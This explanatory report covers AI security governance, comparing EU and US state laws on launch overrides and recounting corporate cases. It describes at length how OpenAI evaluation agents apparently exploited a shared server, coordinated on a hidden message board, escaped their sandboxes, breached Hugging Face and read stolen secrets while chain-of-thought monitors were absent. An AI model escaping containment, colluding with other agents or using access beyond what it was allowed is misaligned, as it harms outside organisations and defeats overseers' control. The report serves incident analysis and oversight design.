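Under the code, a company therefore has to find a risk acceptable before launching. It can't call the risk unacceptable and launch anyway. But the company also writes the criteria, so a determined executive has some room to reach that finding. The code limits this mainly by requiring the company to explain its reasoning to a regulator.

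The company does so in a *model report*, which it sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the company accepts the risks and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's new requirement evidently comes from this rule. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

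Signatories must also keep track of key risk management decisions so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. An executive's decision to reject the safety group's advice on a launch would surely count as a key decision. The code does not specifically require a company to record dissent or send it to the regulator. But an account of the decision would be seriously misleading if it left out that the people responsible for safety had advised against the launch.

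The code divides responsibilities much as the email company does. It suggests that executives in charge of research or products should own the risks, because their work creates them. An executive who doesn't run research or product development should support and monitor the risk management. A board committee or another independent body should oversee both, and auditors should give that body assurance that the process works.

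Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

The code is weaker for decisions made before launch. Its duties apply during development too, but the AI Office may not see the full model report until the model goes on sale. If an executive overrode security in January to keep a dangerous test running, and the model went on sale in June, the office might not learn of the override until June, or might never learn of it if the report covered only the finished product.

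### California: follow the rules you publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes.

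The state can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary. If a company's framework required the security chief's written agreement before any model launch, and the chief executive launched a model without it, the company would have broken the law. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

If a company's framework gives the chief executive the final decision, launching against advice complies with it. The law doesn't reward a company for adopting a stricter rule but can penalize it for breaking one, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can also drop a strict rule if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore not learn of the change until after the launch that prompted it.

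It is also unclear whether a breach of OpenAI's rules on who decides would break California's law. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that law, but the rules are in an older framework, which the new one refers to only for "additional detail". A court might have to settle the question.

SB 53 does not specifically require a company to record or report overrides. A company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It could mention an override in either, but it could probably write a truthful summary without doing so. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, so a company that secretly broke its own rule would risk violating the law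 if it claimed to have followed that rule.

A company also does not have to report an override as a safety incident under this law unless something goes badly wrong. Critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an executive waived the protection on a set of weights and a thief copied them, the company would not have to report the theft under this law if nobody was hurt. The company has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

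The whistleblower provision may be the most useful one for a security engineer who has been overridden. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the act. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and show the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. An objection could therefore reach the board even if the chief executive didn't want it to. But the engineer has to decide to report it, and up to three months could pass before the board sees it, which is too slow if the launch is a few days away.

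### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

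The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went much further. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An executive could still have overruled the safety staff, but a court could then have judged whether the decision was reasonable. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's, which relies on publication and reporting. New York will probably learn about a disastrous override sooner than California would, but it may not learn about one that happens to turn out well.

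Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows a similar pattern and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Must a company record an override? | Must it disclose one? | Will anyone audit it? |
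|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, in effect: it must keep track of key decisions and justify accepted risks | To the AI Office, as part of explaining how it decided; the public sees at most a summary | Not routinely, but the AI Office can ask for the records |
| California's SB 53 | Not specifically | Not unless leaving it out would make a required statement misleading, or it leads to a reportable incident | No |
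| New York's RAISE Act | Not specifically | Much as in California, with faster reports of incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not specifically, though auditors will need evidence | Much as in California | Yes, every year from 2028 |

Audits could change how companies behave before anyone reads the results. An auditor checking whether a company follows its framework will want to see which models the safety group reviewed, what it recommended and what the chief executive did. A company that expects those questions has a reason to start keeping good records in 2027.

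How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors compare those records with. Suppose a safety group recommended delaying 6 of a company's 20 launches in a year, and the chief executive went ahead with all 20 on schedule. If the framework gives the chief executive the final say, an auditor who checks only for compliance would find no violation. An auditor who also reported the six rejected recommendations would give the board, the regulator and perhaps the public a better idea of how the company treats safety advice.

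## How were security decisions made before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI staff saw signs that AI agents were getting around their isolation about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff investigated two more alerts before the attack. They let the tests continue after the first of these and restarted them two days after the second. The leaders who handled the second alert didn't know what their colleagues had already seen. The tests ran without the monitors that OpenAI used on much of its other work, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone formally accepted that risk.

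### Six weeks of decisions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. They got out by exploiting flaws in a shared internal server that supplied them with software, then used exposed login details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

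| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
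| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Staff had not noticed that agents were compromising Hugging Face | None |
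| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

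The first message on the board, on 12 May, only asked other agents for a missing file, so it would have been easy to dismiss as a curiosity. Forbidden internet access was harder to dismiss because it meant that the isolation had failed. OpenAI has not said whom the internal team told about the message or the internet access.

The decision on 27 June is harder to understand, because the on-call staff had already worked out much of what was happening. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew this.

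On 5 July staff repaired the server promptly. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed a shared credential and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containing the models. The agents were still looking for other routes. They were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

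The leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the first message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. NASA's senior launch officials had a similar gap in their knowledge before the Challenger launch.

When OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it credited its own security team with discovering the agents' activity (OpenAI, 2026). But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff did not realise that the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. OpenAI's later timeline partly reconciles the two accounts. An internal alert uncovered the activity on OpenAI's network on 19 July, but staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day by comparing evidence with that company.

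OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The security advisory firm IANS took a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). That view fits June and July well, but the responders also lacked monitors that might have shown them what the agents were planning.

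### The standing exemption

OpenAI uses filters to block dangerous hacking requests to the models its customers use, gives those models standing instructions to stay within bounds, and can have a second model review risky actions before they happen. It ran ExploitGym without these protections to measure the most its models could do. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

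OpenAI also had *chain-of-thought monitors*, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of trouble. Before the incident, these monitors covered many of OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

Measuring the models' full abilities required switching off the filters, but it didn't require leaving out the monitors. A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff wouldn't have changed the model's score unless someone stopped the run.

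OpenAI's only explanation for the missing monitors is that it had focused them on coding work more than on research. Perhaps nobody decided to leave evaluations out. Either way, this looks like a standing exemption, because a whole class of dangerous work ran without an important control. OpenAI has not published an end date for the arrangement or named anyone who approved it.

Network isolation was the main control compensating for the other protections being off. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but many agents shared one server and one credential, so a flaw in the server could help all of them at once. OpenAI now says every security goal needs several independent controls.

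The test itself made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The experts who built the test had speculated that a few tasks might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a risk assessment, OpenAI could have considered what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't finish. It could then have removed the tasks most likely to be impossible or given the agents a safe way to stop.

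After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not report whether these additions would also have lowered the models' test scores, so it's unclear how much they would have limited what the test could measure.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it rests on a test that OpenAI ran itself after the incident. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation so that they would recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say how much its current monitors benefited from that work.

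Paging security staff helps only if someone then stops the run. The alert on 27 June gave staff two weeks' warning, but they let the run continue.

### What employees and researchers say they reported

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing, according to emails seen by The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

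The emails were a security objection, and the reply in effect overrode it. The published account does not mention a limit on how long the tests could continue without better monitoring, or an executive who agreed to take responsibility for the risk.

It is less clear how directly this exchange led to the attack. The published account doesn't say whether the employees were writing about ExploitGym. OpenAI also says it never intended to release the research model responsible for most of the attack, so a release date can't easily explain why that model ran unmonitored. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, took the same test and played a smaller part in the attack. If executives had responded to the emails by requiring monitors on all such tests, the rule would have covered both models.

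A longer Chinese-language account of the newspaper's article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that employees had been raising concerns about testing for months. They said the company ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A company president can normally delay work or pay for more protection, so Brockman could have been a suitable risk owner. The article doesn't say whether he had that role or who answered the emails.

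Outside researchers described similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One of its researchers said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI at first questioned Hacktron's methods, and Stuckey, writing in a Slack channel shared with the researchers, disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

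In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a ChatGPT flaw that could let an attacker who had already broken into a user's device read all of the user's private chats. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report sat unprocessed in OpenAI's official bug programme until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

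Neither flaw caused the attack on Hugging Face, but the two cases suggest that how OpenAI handled a warning could depend on how persistent the person who gave it was. However, these are only two cases, and researchers whose reports OpenAI handled well had less reason to talk to a journalist.

Complaints about other kinds of security came out later. In October OpenAI revealed that someone had hidden a recording device in a conference room used by its executives. Several former employees were not surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

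OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for them and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He said OpenAI was improving its practices as its models became more capable, but acknowledged it needed to move faster. It had slowed some AI development to strengthen security in research and testing. He thanked the Hacktron researchers for sharing their findings.

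### Did anyone accept the risk?

OpenAI has not published a risk acceptance for the ExploitGym runs or said that one exists. Its technical report doesn't identify anyone who approved running the tests without monitors. It also doesn't say who advised against stopping the run on 27 June, whether that person consulted a manager, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence. OpenAI may have recorded these details internally.

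The independent investigation did not cover these decisions either. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents during training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their task.

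Almost everything public about OpenAI's decisions comes from the company itself or from employees speaking anonymously. More may emerge from California's lawsuit against the company and from state investigations. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. When OpenAI published the technical report, it was still reviewing how its own procedures had shaped its response.

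### The new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's main change is to make staff justify letting a suspicious run continue. Its monitors page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. Responders can end the experiment immediately. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

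On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued by default unless someone decided to stop it. Staff had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the server, so they couldn't have called the alert false. The new rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert counted as severe.

OpenAI is also developing *severity triggers*, which are rules set in advance for which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June. With a clear list, the team that noticed the message board in May would not have had to judge on its own whether it was important.

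The company has promised clearer rules about who can pause or end a run, isolate systems and approve a restart. It hasn't published the job titles of those who will hold these powers. On 26 August it was still working on the triggers and decision rights, so the 30-minute rule was further along than the other rules.

A faster pause on 19 July might have prevented agents from using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own systems. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at about 14:43, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert concerned unusual use of credentials, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause.

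Staff also need to find everything they want to stop. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by type of agent, task or workload, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to a page.

These rules leave some room for overrides. OpenAI "expects" staff to pause after 30 minutes, but it hasn't said who could tell them to carry on or whether that person would have to record the reason. The rules also depend on working systems, but the automatic shutdown failed during the escape on 20 September, and in October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

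### What could an exception process have changed?

A process like the email company's, with a register, end dates and a named executive to accept each risk, would have helped OpenAI only if there had already been a requirement to monitor these tests. Without one, nobody would have needed to request an exception. OpenAI announced its rule for evaluations after the attack.

Under such a rule, the research team would have had to request an exception and explain each missing protection separately. It had a good case for switching off the filters, but a much weaker one for leaving off the monitors. An approver might still have agreed to save time or computing, but the request would at least have made that choice visible.

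The register entry could also have listed network isolation as the compensating control and set the exception to end if any agent reached the internet. That might have stopped the tests in May. But the early activity happened in training runs, so an entry for evaluations would have caught it only if the register showed that both kinds of work depended on the same server.

Requiring an executive's signature could have made the most difference on 27 June. Once responders knew that agents were using the server to move through the network, the on-call staff would have had to stop the run or ask an executive to accept a new and larger risk. The executive might have signed, since OpenAI's executives had already put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, if the newspaper's account is right. But someone senior would have learned about the message board from the request, and the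 leaders who took over on 5 July could have found the request in the register.

Before the restart on 7 July, an approver who knew about May and June would also have had reason to doubt that rebuilding the server had solved the problem. They could have allowed a small trial first, with staff or monitors reading the agents' reasoning. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, so a trial might have exposed the new route. But a few agents might have missed a route that a much larger group found.

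An expiry date is a less reliable safeguard here because its value depends on when it falls. The breach on 11 July came about 46 days after the first observations in late May and 14 days after the alert of 27 June. If an exception was equally likely to have begun on any day, its chance of coming up for renewal in each period would have been as follows.

| Length of exception | Renewal between late May and the breach | Renewal between 27 June and the breach |
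|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Certain | 47% |
| 90 days | 51% | 16% |
| One year | 13% | 4% |

A renewal would have helped only if the approver had heard about the warning signs. Otherwise, the team could have truthfully reported that it had finished its tests on time and knew of no harm to outsiders. Ending the exception when isolation failed would have been much quicker than waiting for the renewal date.

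OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff received in June or how many were harmless. If they had cleared a hundred false alarms that month, their advice on 27 June was a more understandable mistake, and a rule to stop after every alert would have caused many needless stops. That is a reason to define severe alerts carefully, but any reasonable definition would include agents moving through a network without permission.

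An exception process would not have caught some failures, because a team won't request an exception for a mistake it doesn't know it has made. Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models broke into real companies during tests. Both attributed these cases to a contractor, Irregular, that had mistakenly given the models internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Although OpenAI's staff couldn't have listed the server's undiscovered flaws, they could have recorded that the isolation depended on there being none, and that the test was designed to measure how well the models could break software. An approver who read both statements would have had good reason to ask for a second barrier, or at least for the monitors.

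## What are the signs that a company launches before security is consulted?

The clearest sign is that a company announces a launch before its security staff have seen the product, or files an exception when customers are already using it. In either case, the security decision comes too late to matter. Companies rarely publish the dates of these steps, so most known cases come from lawsuits, former employees and journalists. In several of them, security staff gave advice in time, but the company went ahead without acting on it.

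### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Earlier that year, the company had settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under an order that required it to assess the risks of every new or changed product before launch. On 4 November the company cut about half its staff. Within days the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer had resigned. They were the last three members of the committee that worked out how to comply with the order.

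Most of what outsiders know about the next few weeks comes from former employees' testimony cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). Musk wanted to immediately launch a new version of Twitter Blue, which let people pay for a verified account. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that the product team worked so fast that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's process. Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering, said that some of his team's advice was not followed, including ways to stop people from buying verification to impersonate someone else. Impostors did buy it, including one who posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The company suspended the service the day after launch.

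The security team had warned about the failure that followed, but it lacked the time for a proper review and the authority to delay the launch.

Musk assured a security manager that he himself was "the single person responsible". That gave the risk a named owner with authority, but Musk was also demanding the launch, so the same person was both requester and approver. There was also hardly anyone left to do the work. Lea Kissner, the former security chief, testified that about half of the controls in the security programme had nobody in charge, and Kieran put the figure at about 37% for the privacy controls.

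In December Musk had servers moved to another data centre within days or weeks. Company policy required staff to wipe servers before moving them out of a building, but they had no time to work out a compliant method and moved the servers unwiped. Objections sometimes succeeded. After Musk reportedly ordered "full access" to everything for an outside journalist, longtime security staff intervened, and other employees looked things up for the journalist instead.

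The company, by then called X Corp., had asked a court in July 2023 to end the settlement and spare Musk from testifying. It argued that the FTC's investigation had "become tainted by bias" (Morris, 2023, *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday*). CyberScoop reported that the company also accused the agency of making burdensome demands about matters remote from privacy and security. The judge refused the request in November because the court had no power over an order that the FTC itself had issued (Insurance Journal, 2023). The ruling did not settle whether the company had broken the order. The government's lawyers chose which testimony to quote, and the company sent only an automatic message when Fortune asked about it.

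### Microsoft's login software

Andrew Harris worked on a Microsoft team that helped important customers after they were hacked. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2024 that he had spent years warning colleagues about a flaw in Active Directory Federation Services, software that lets people log in once and then use many programs. An intruder in a customer's own servers could copy a secret key from the software and use it to forge logins to the customer's cloud accounts. These logins looked genuine, so they left little trace.

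Microsoft's security response centre declined to treat this as a flaw that needed fixing. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to get into the customer's servers, and that this was the "security boundary". Former employees said the term had no formal definition at the time. Harris then suggested that the company tell customers to turn off the single login until it had a permanent fix.

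By his account, the product managers agreed that the problem was serious but disagreed that they should act quickly. A public warning might have tipped off attackers. Turning off the feature would have kept federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud, and might have hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract. The managers planned a replacement but had no clear date for it.

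Harris left in August 2020. Months later, it emerged that Russian hackers had used the weakness to steal data from US agencies in the campaign that began with SolarWinds' software. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering the replacement in 2022.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Some evidence supports the claim of consensus. The security firm CyberArk found the same weakness independently, and when it raised it in a chat group of about ten researchers from various companies, the others were dismissive. Harris also now works for a Microsoft competitor.

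Security staff at Microsoft considered the flaw more than once. But managers tolerated a risk to customers for years without telling most of them, and apparently without setting an end date or making a named executive accountable for it.

### The withdrawal of Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new line of PCs going on sale on 18 June. The feature takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft promised encryption, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept its data in a plain-text database, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft should recall Windows Recall*. Encrypting a disk protects the data on a stolen laptop, but it doesn't stop malicious software from reading files while the owner is logged in.

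On 7 June Microsoft said Recall would be off unless users turned it on, and added encryption that would unlock the pictures only after users proved who they were. On 13 June it dropped the general launch and said volunteers in its testing programme would get Recall first, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). The company presented both changes as a response to feedback and repeated that security was its top priority.

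The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) concluded that Recall appeared to have gone through no security review, but it inferred this from how the product turned out. Microsoft's reviewers could also have missed the weakness, or found it and been overruled. The dates show only that the company strengthened the protection 18 days after announcing the product, once outsiders had criticised it.

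Recall reached ordinary users in April 2025, still off by default. The extra ten months made it safer, but GeekWire (2026) reports that researchers have kept finding ways to copy its screenshots, so it remains unclear whether anyone can secure such a product. When GeekWire asked Microsoft about its plans, the company pointed to a 2024 security update and a 2025 blog post.

### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a summary of a New Yorker investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. A Microsoft spokesperson at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

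OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, yet its leadership reportedly didn't know about it at the time, so perhaps someone more junior gave the advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. The test was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The judge in Musk's lawsuit dismissed his claims after the jury sided with Altman (KTVU's *Live updates*), but the claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict didn't settle who should have approved the test.

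The companies had a formal launch gate, but Microsoft could evidently give users the model without the board's approval, so the gate worked only if Microsoft chose to wait for that approval. The test also seems to have produced useful warnings. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, described evidence that the chatbot had serious problems there months before its launch in the West.

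### OpenAI and Google

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In the version of the article carried by AsiaOne, they said that outsiders, including foreign governments, could have obtained sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

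The same sources said that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the environments in which OpenAI tested its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI replied that internal tools now get regular reviews, that it restricts access to sensitive work, and that its main code repository does not contain model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

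These complaints are about how well OpenAI protected its own secrets, and they don't show whether security staff reviewed ChatGPT before launch. More direct evidence of hurried testing comes from 2025, when, according to Storyboard18, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI's testers had recently had only a few days to check new models. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. That could well be true, but staff would still need time to act on the results.

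Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. The company said that it had tested the model for safety before release and hadn't published the card because the release was experimental. If that is true, the documentation was late but the testing was not. However, anyone could try the experimental version, and if a company accepts this reason for a public release, it can exempt later releases by calling them experimental too.

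### Signs inside the company

A fixed launch date proves little by itself, because customers and suppliers need one. But a company that has a date and no fallback has in effect already decided what to launch, whatever the tests find. Before the release of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's testers knew that time would be tight. An OpenAI representative told reporters that the testers had agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier version, which they had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The testers also rehearsed the tests before the model was ready (Sun Journal).

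An exception filed after launch is too late to set conditions on the launch, but it is still worth filing because it can limit what happens next. However, the person filing it already knows whether anything has gone wrong, which may affect how they describe the risk.

A register with no refusals is suspicious only if it lists enough requests. If a careful approver would refuse one request in ten, the chance of approving 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%, while the chance of approving five in a row is 59%.

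An exception can lack an end date even when the form has a box for one. Dustin Childs, who used to work at Microsoft's security response centre, said staff often told researchers that the fix would be in the next version of a product, which could be years away.

Another bad sign is that a requester's own manager approves the exception, since the two usually share a deadline. In the extreme case, there is no approver. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote to regulators about press reports that Twitter had told engineers to "self-certify" their work.

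Finally, objections may exist only in chat, calls and people's memories. After his first meeting with the product managers, Harris wrote himself a reminder on a whiteboard at home. ProPublica could corroborate his story because three colleagues remembered his complaints. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring did leave a dated record, but the executives could apparently reply without signing to accept the risk.

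### Signs that outsiders can see

People outside a company can see who leaves and when it publishes fixes and documents, but they can't read its exception register.

When a company fixes a product after outsiders publish criticism of it, as Microsoft did with Recall, the critics have achieved something that internal review had not. The fix may also mean that the company responds well to criticism. Microsoft did worse in an earlier case, when it had known about a flaw for years and changed its advice only after an attack.

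Late or missing safety documents are weaker evidence that a company launched before consulting security. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a new safety report. When CyberScoop asked why, a spokesperson cited the company's framework, which concentrates on releases that might reach a danger threshold not covered by an existing report. A company can therefore skip a new report and still follow its own rules. It is more useful to check whether someone decided before the launch that no new report was needed, and recorded that decision.

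Unanswered reports from researchers are hard to interpret from outside because security teams receive so many. Former employees of Microsoft's response centre said it got hundreds or even thousands a month and was always short of staff. Researchers can be wrong, and some overrate their findings, but an understaffed centre also has a reason to look for grounds to close a report.

Departures deserve more attention when several happen at once. Ernst & Young, which was supposed to assess Twitter's security programme under the FTC's order, also gave up the job in February 2023. Its main contact at Twitter had changed six times in two months, and it doubted that any executive could vouch for the programme. Its concerns are more credible than most because it gave up a paying client.

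All ten signs can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The company announces a launch date before booking a security review | Customers need a date, and managers have a fallback | Ask what would launch on that date if the product failed its tests |
| Staff file exceptions after launch | An emergency, or a weakness that nobody had noticed | Compare the filing date with the first message that mentions the weakness |
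| The register has no refusals | Security talks teams out of bad requests before they file | Ask for withdrawn requests and for the narrower versions that replaced them |
| Exceptions have no end date | The fix depends on a supplier | Look for a review date and a person who is chasing the supplier |
| The requester's own manager approves | The risk is small enough for that manager | Check who approved the largest risks |
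| Objections appear only in chat | The team fixed the problem the same day | Pick ten objections from chat and trace each to a fix or a register entry |
| Fixes follow publication | Outsiders found something new | Find the earliest internal report of the same flaw |
| Safety documents arrive after launch | Editing for the public takes time | Ask for the dated internal version that the approver read |
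| Researchers get no reply | Their reports were wrong or repeated earlier ones | Have someone outside the response team re-examine a random sample |
| Security leaders leave | They got better jobs | See how long the posts stay empty and whether successors have the same authority |

Most of these checks require access to internal records, so they suit auditors, directors and regulators better than journalists. Outsiders also hear mainly about launches that went wrong, so a lucky company could skip every review for a year without showing any of the outward signs.

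Several signs from one rushed launch are also weaker evidence than the same number spread over a year, because a single bad week could produce a late exception, a missing end date and an argument recorded only in chat.

### Why a low number of exceptions is ambiguous

A company may have few exceptions because its teams follow the rules closely or because they don't bother to ask for them, and the count alone doesn't show which.

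Suppose the email company launches 40 products and features in a year, and about a quarter of them, or ten, break some security requirement as first designed. The register lists two exceptions. The other eight teams may have fixed the problem before launch, or they may have launched with it and told nobody, as people tend to do when reviews are slow.

The company can find out by testing launches that have no exception. If eight of those 38 launches break a requirement, a random check of ten will catch at least one of them about 94% of the time. If only two do, the same check will miss both more than half the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread evasion but does little to rule out one or two cases.

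A rising number of exceptions can be a good sign. When a company makes exceptions easier to request, the number should go up at first because teams start reporting departures from security policy that they used to hide. A manager who has promised the board fewer exceptions will be tempted to discourage requests, which lowers the number but makes the company less safe.

### Three measures

Dates in the register and the release log give a better picture than the number of exceptions. Three measures are easy to calculate:

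- Median lead time = the median, over all launches, of the launch date minus the date of first contact with security
- Late-filing share = exceptions filed after launch ÷ all exceptions for launches
- Renewal rate = exceptions renewed at their end date ÷ exceptions that reached their end date

The register below belongs to a fictional competitor of the email company. A negative number means security first heard of the product after it launched.

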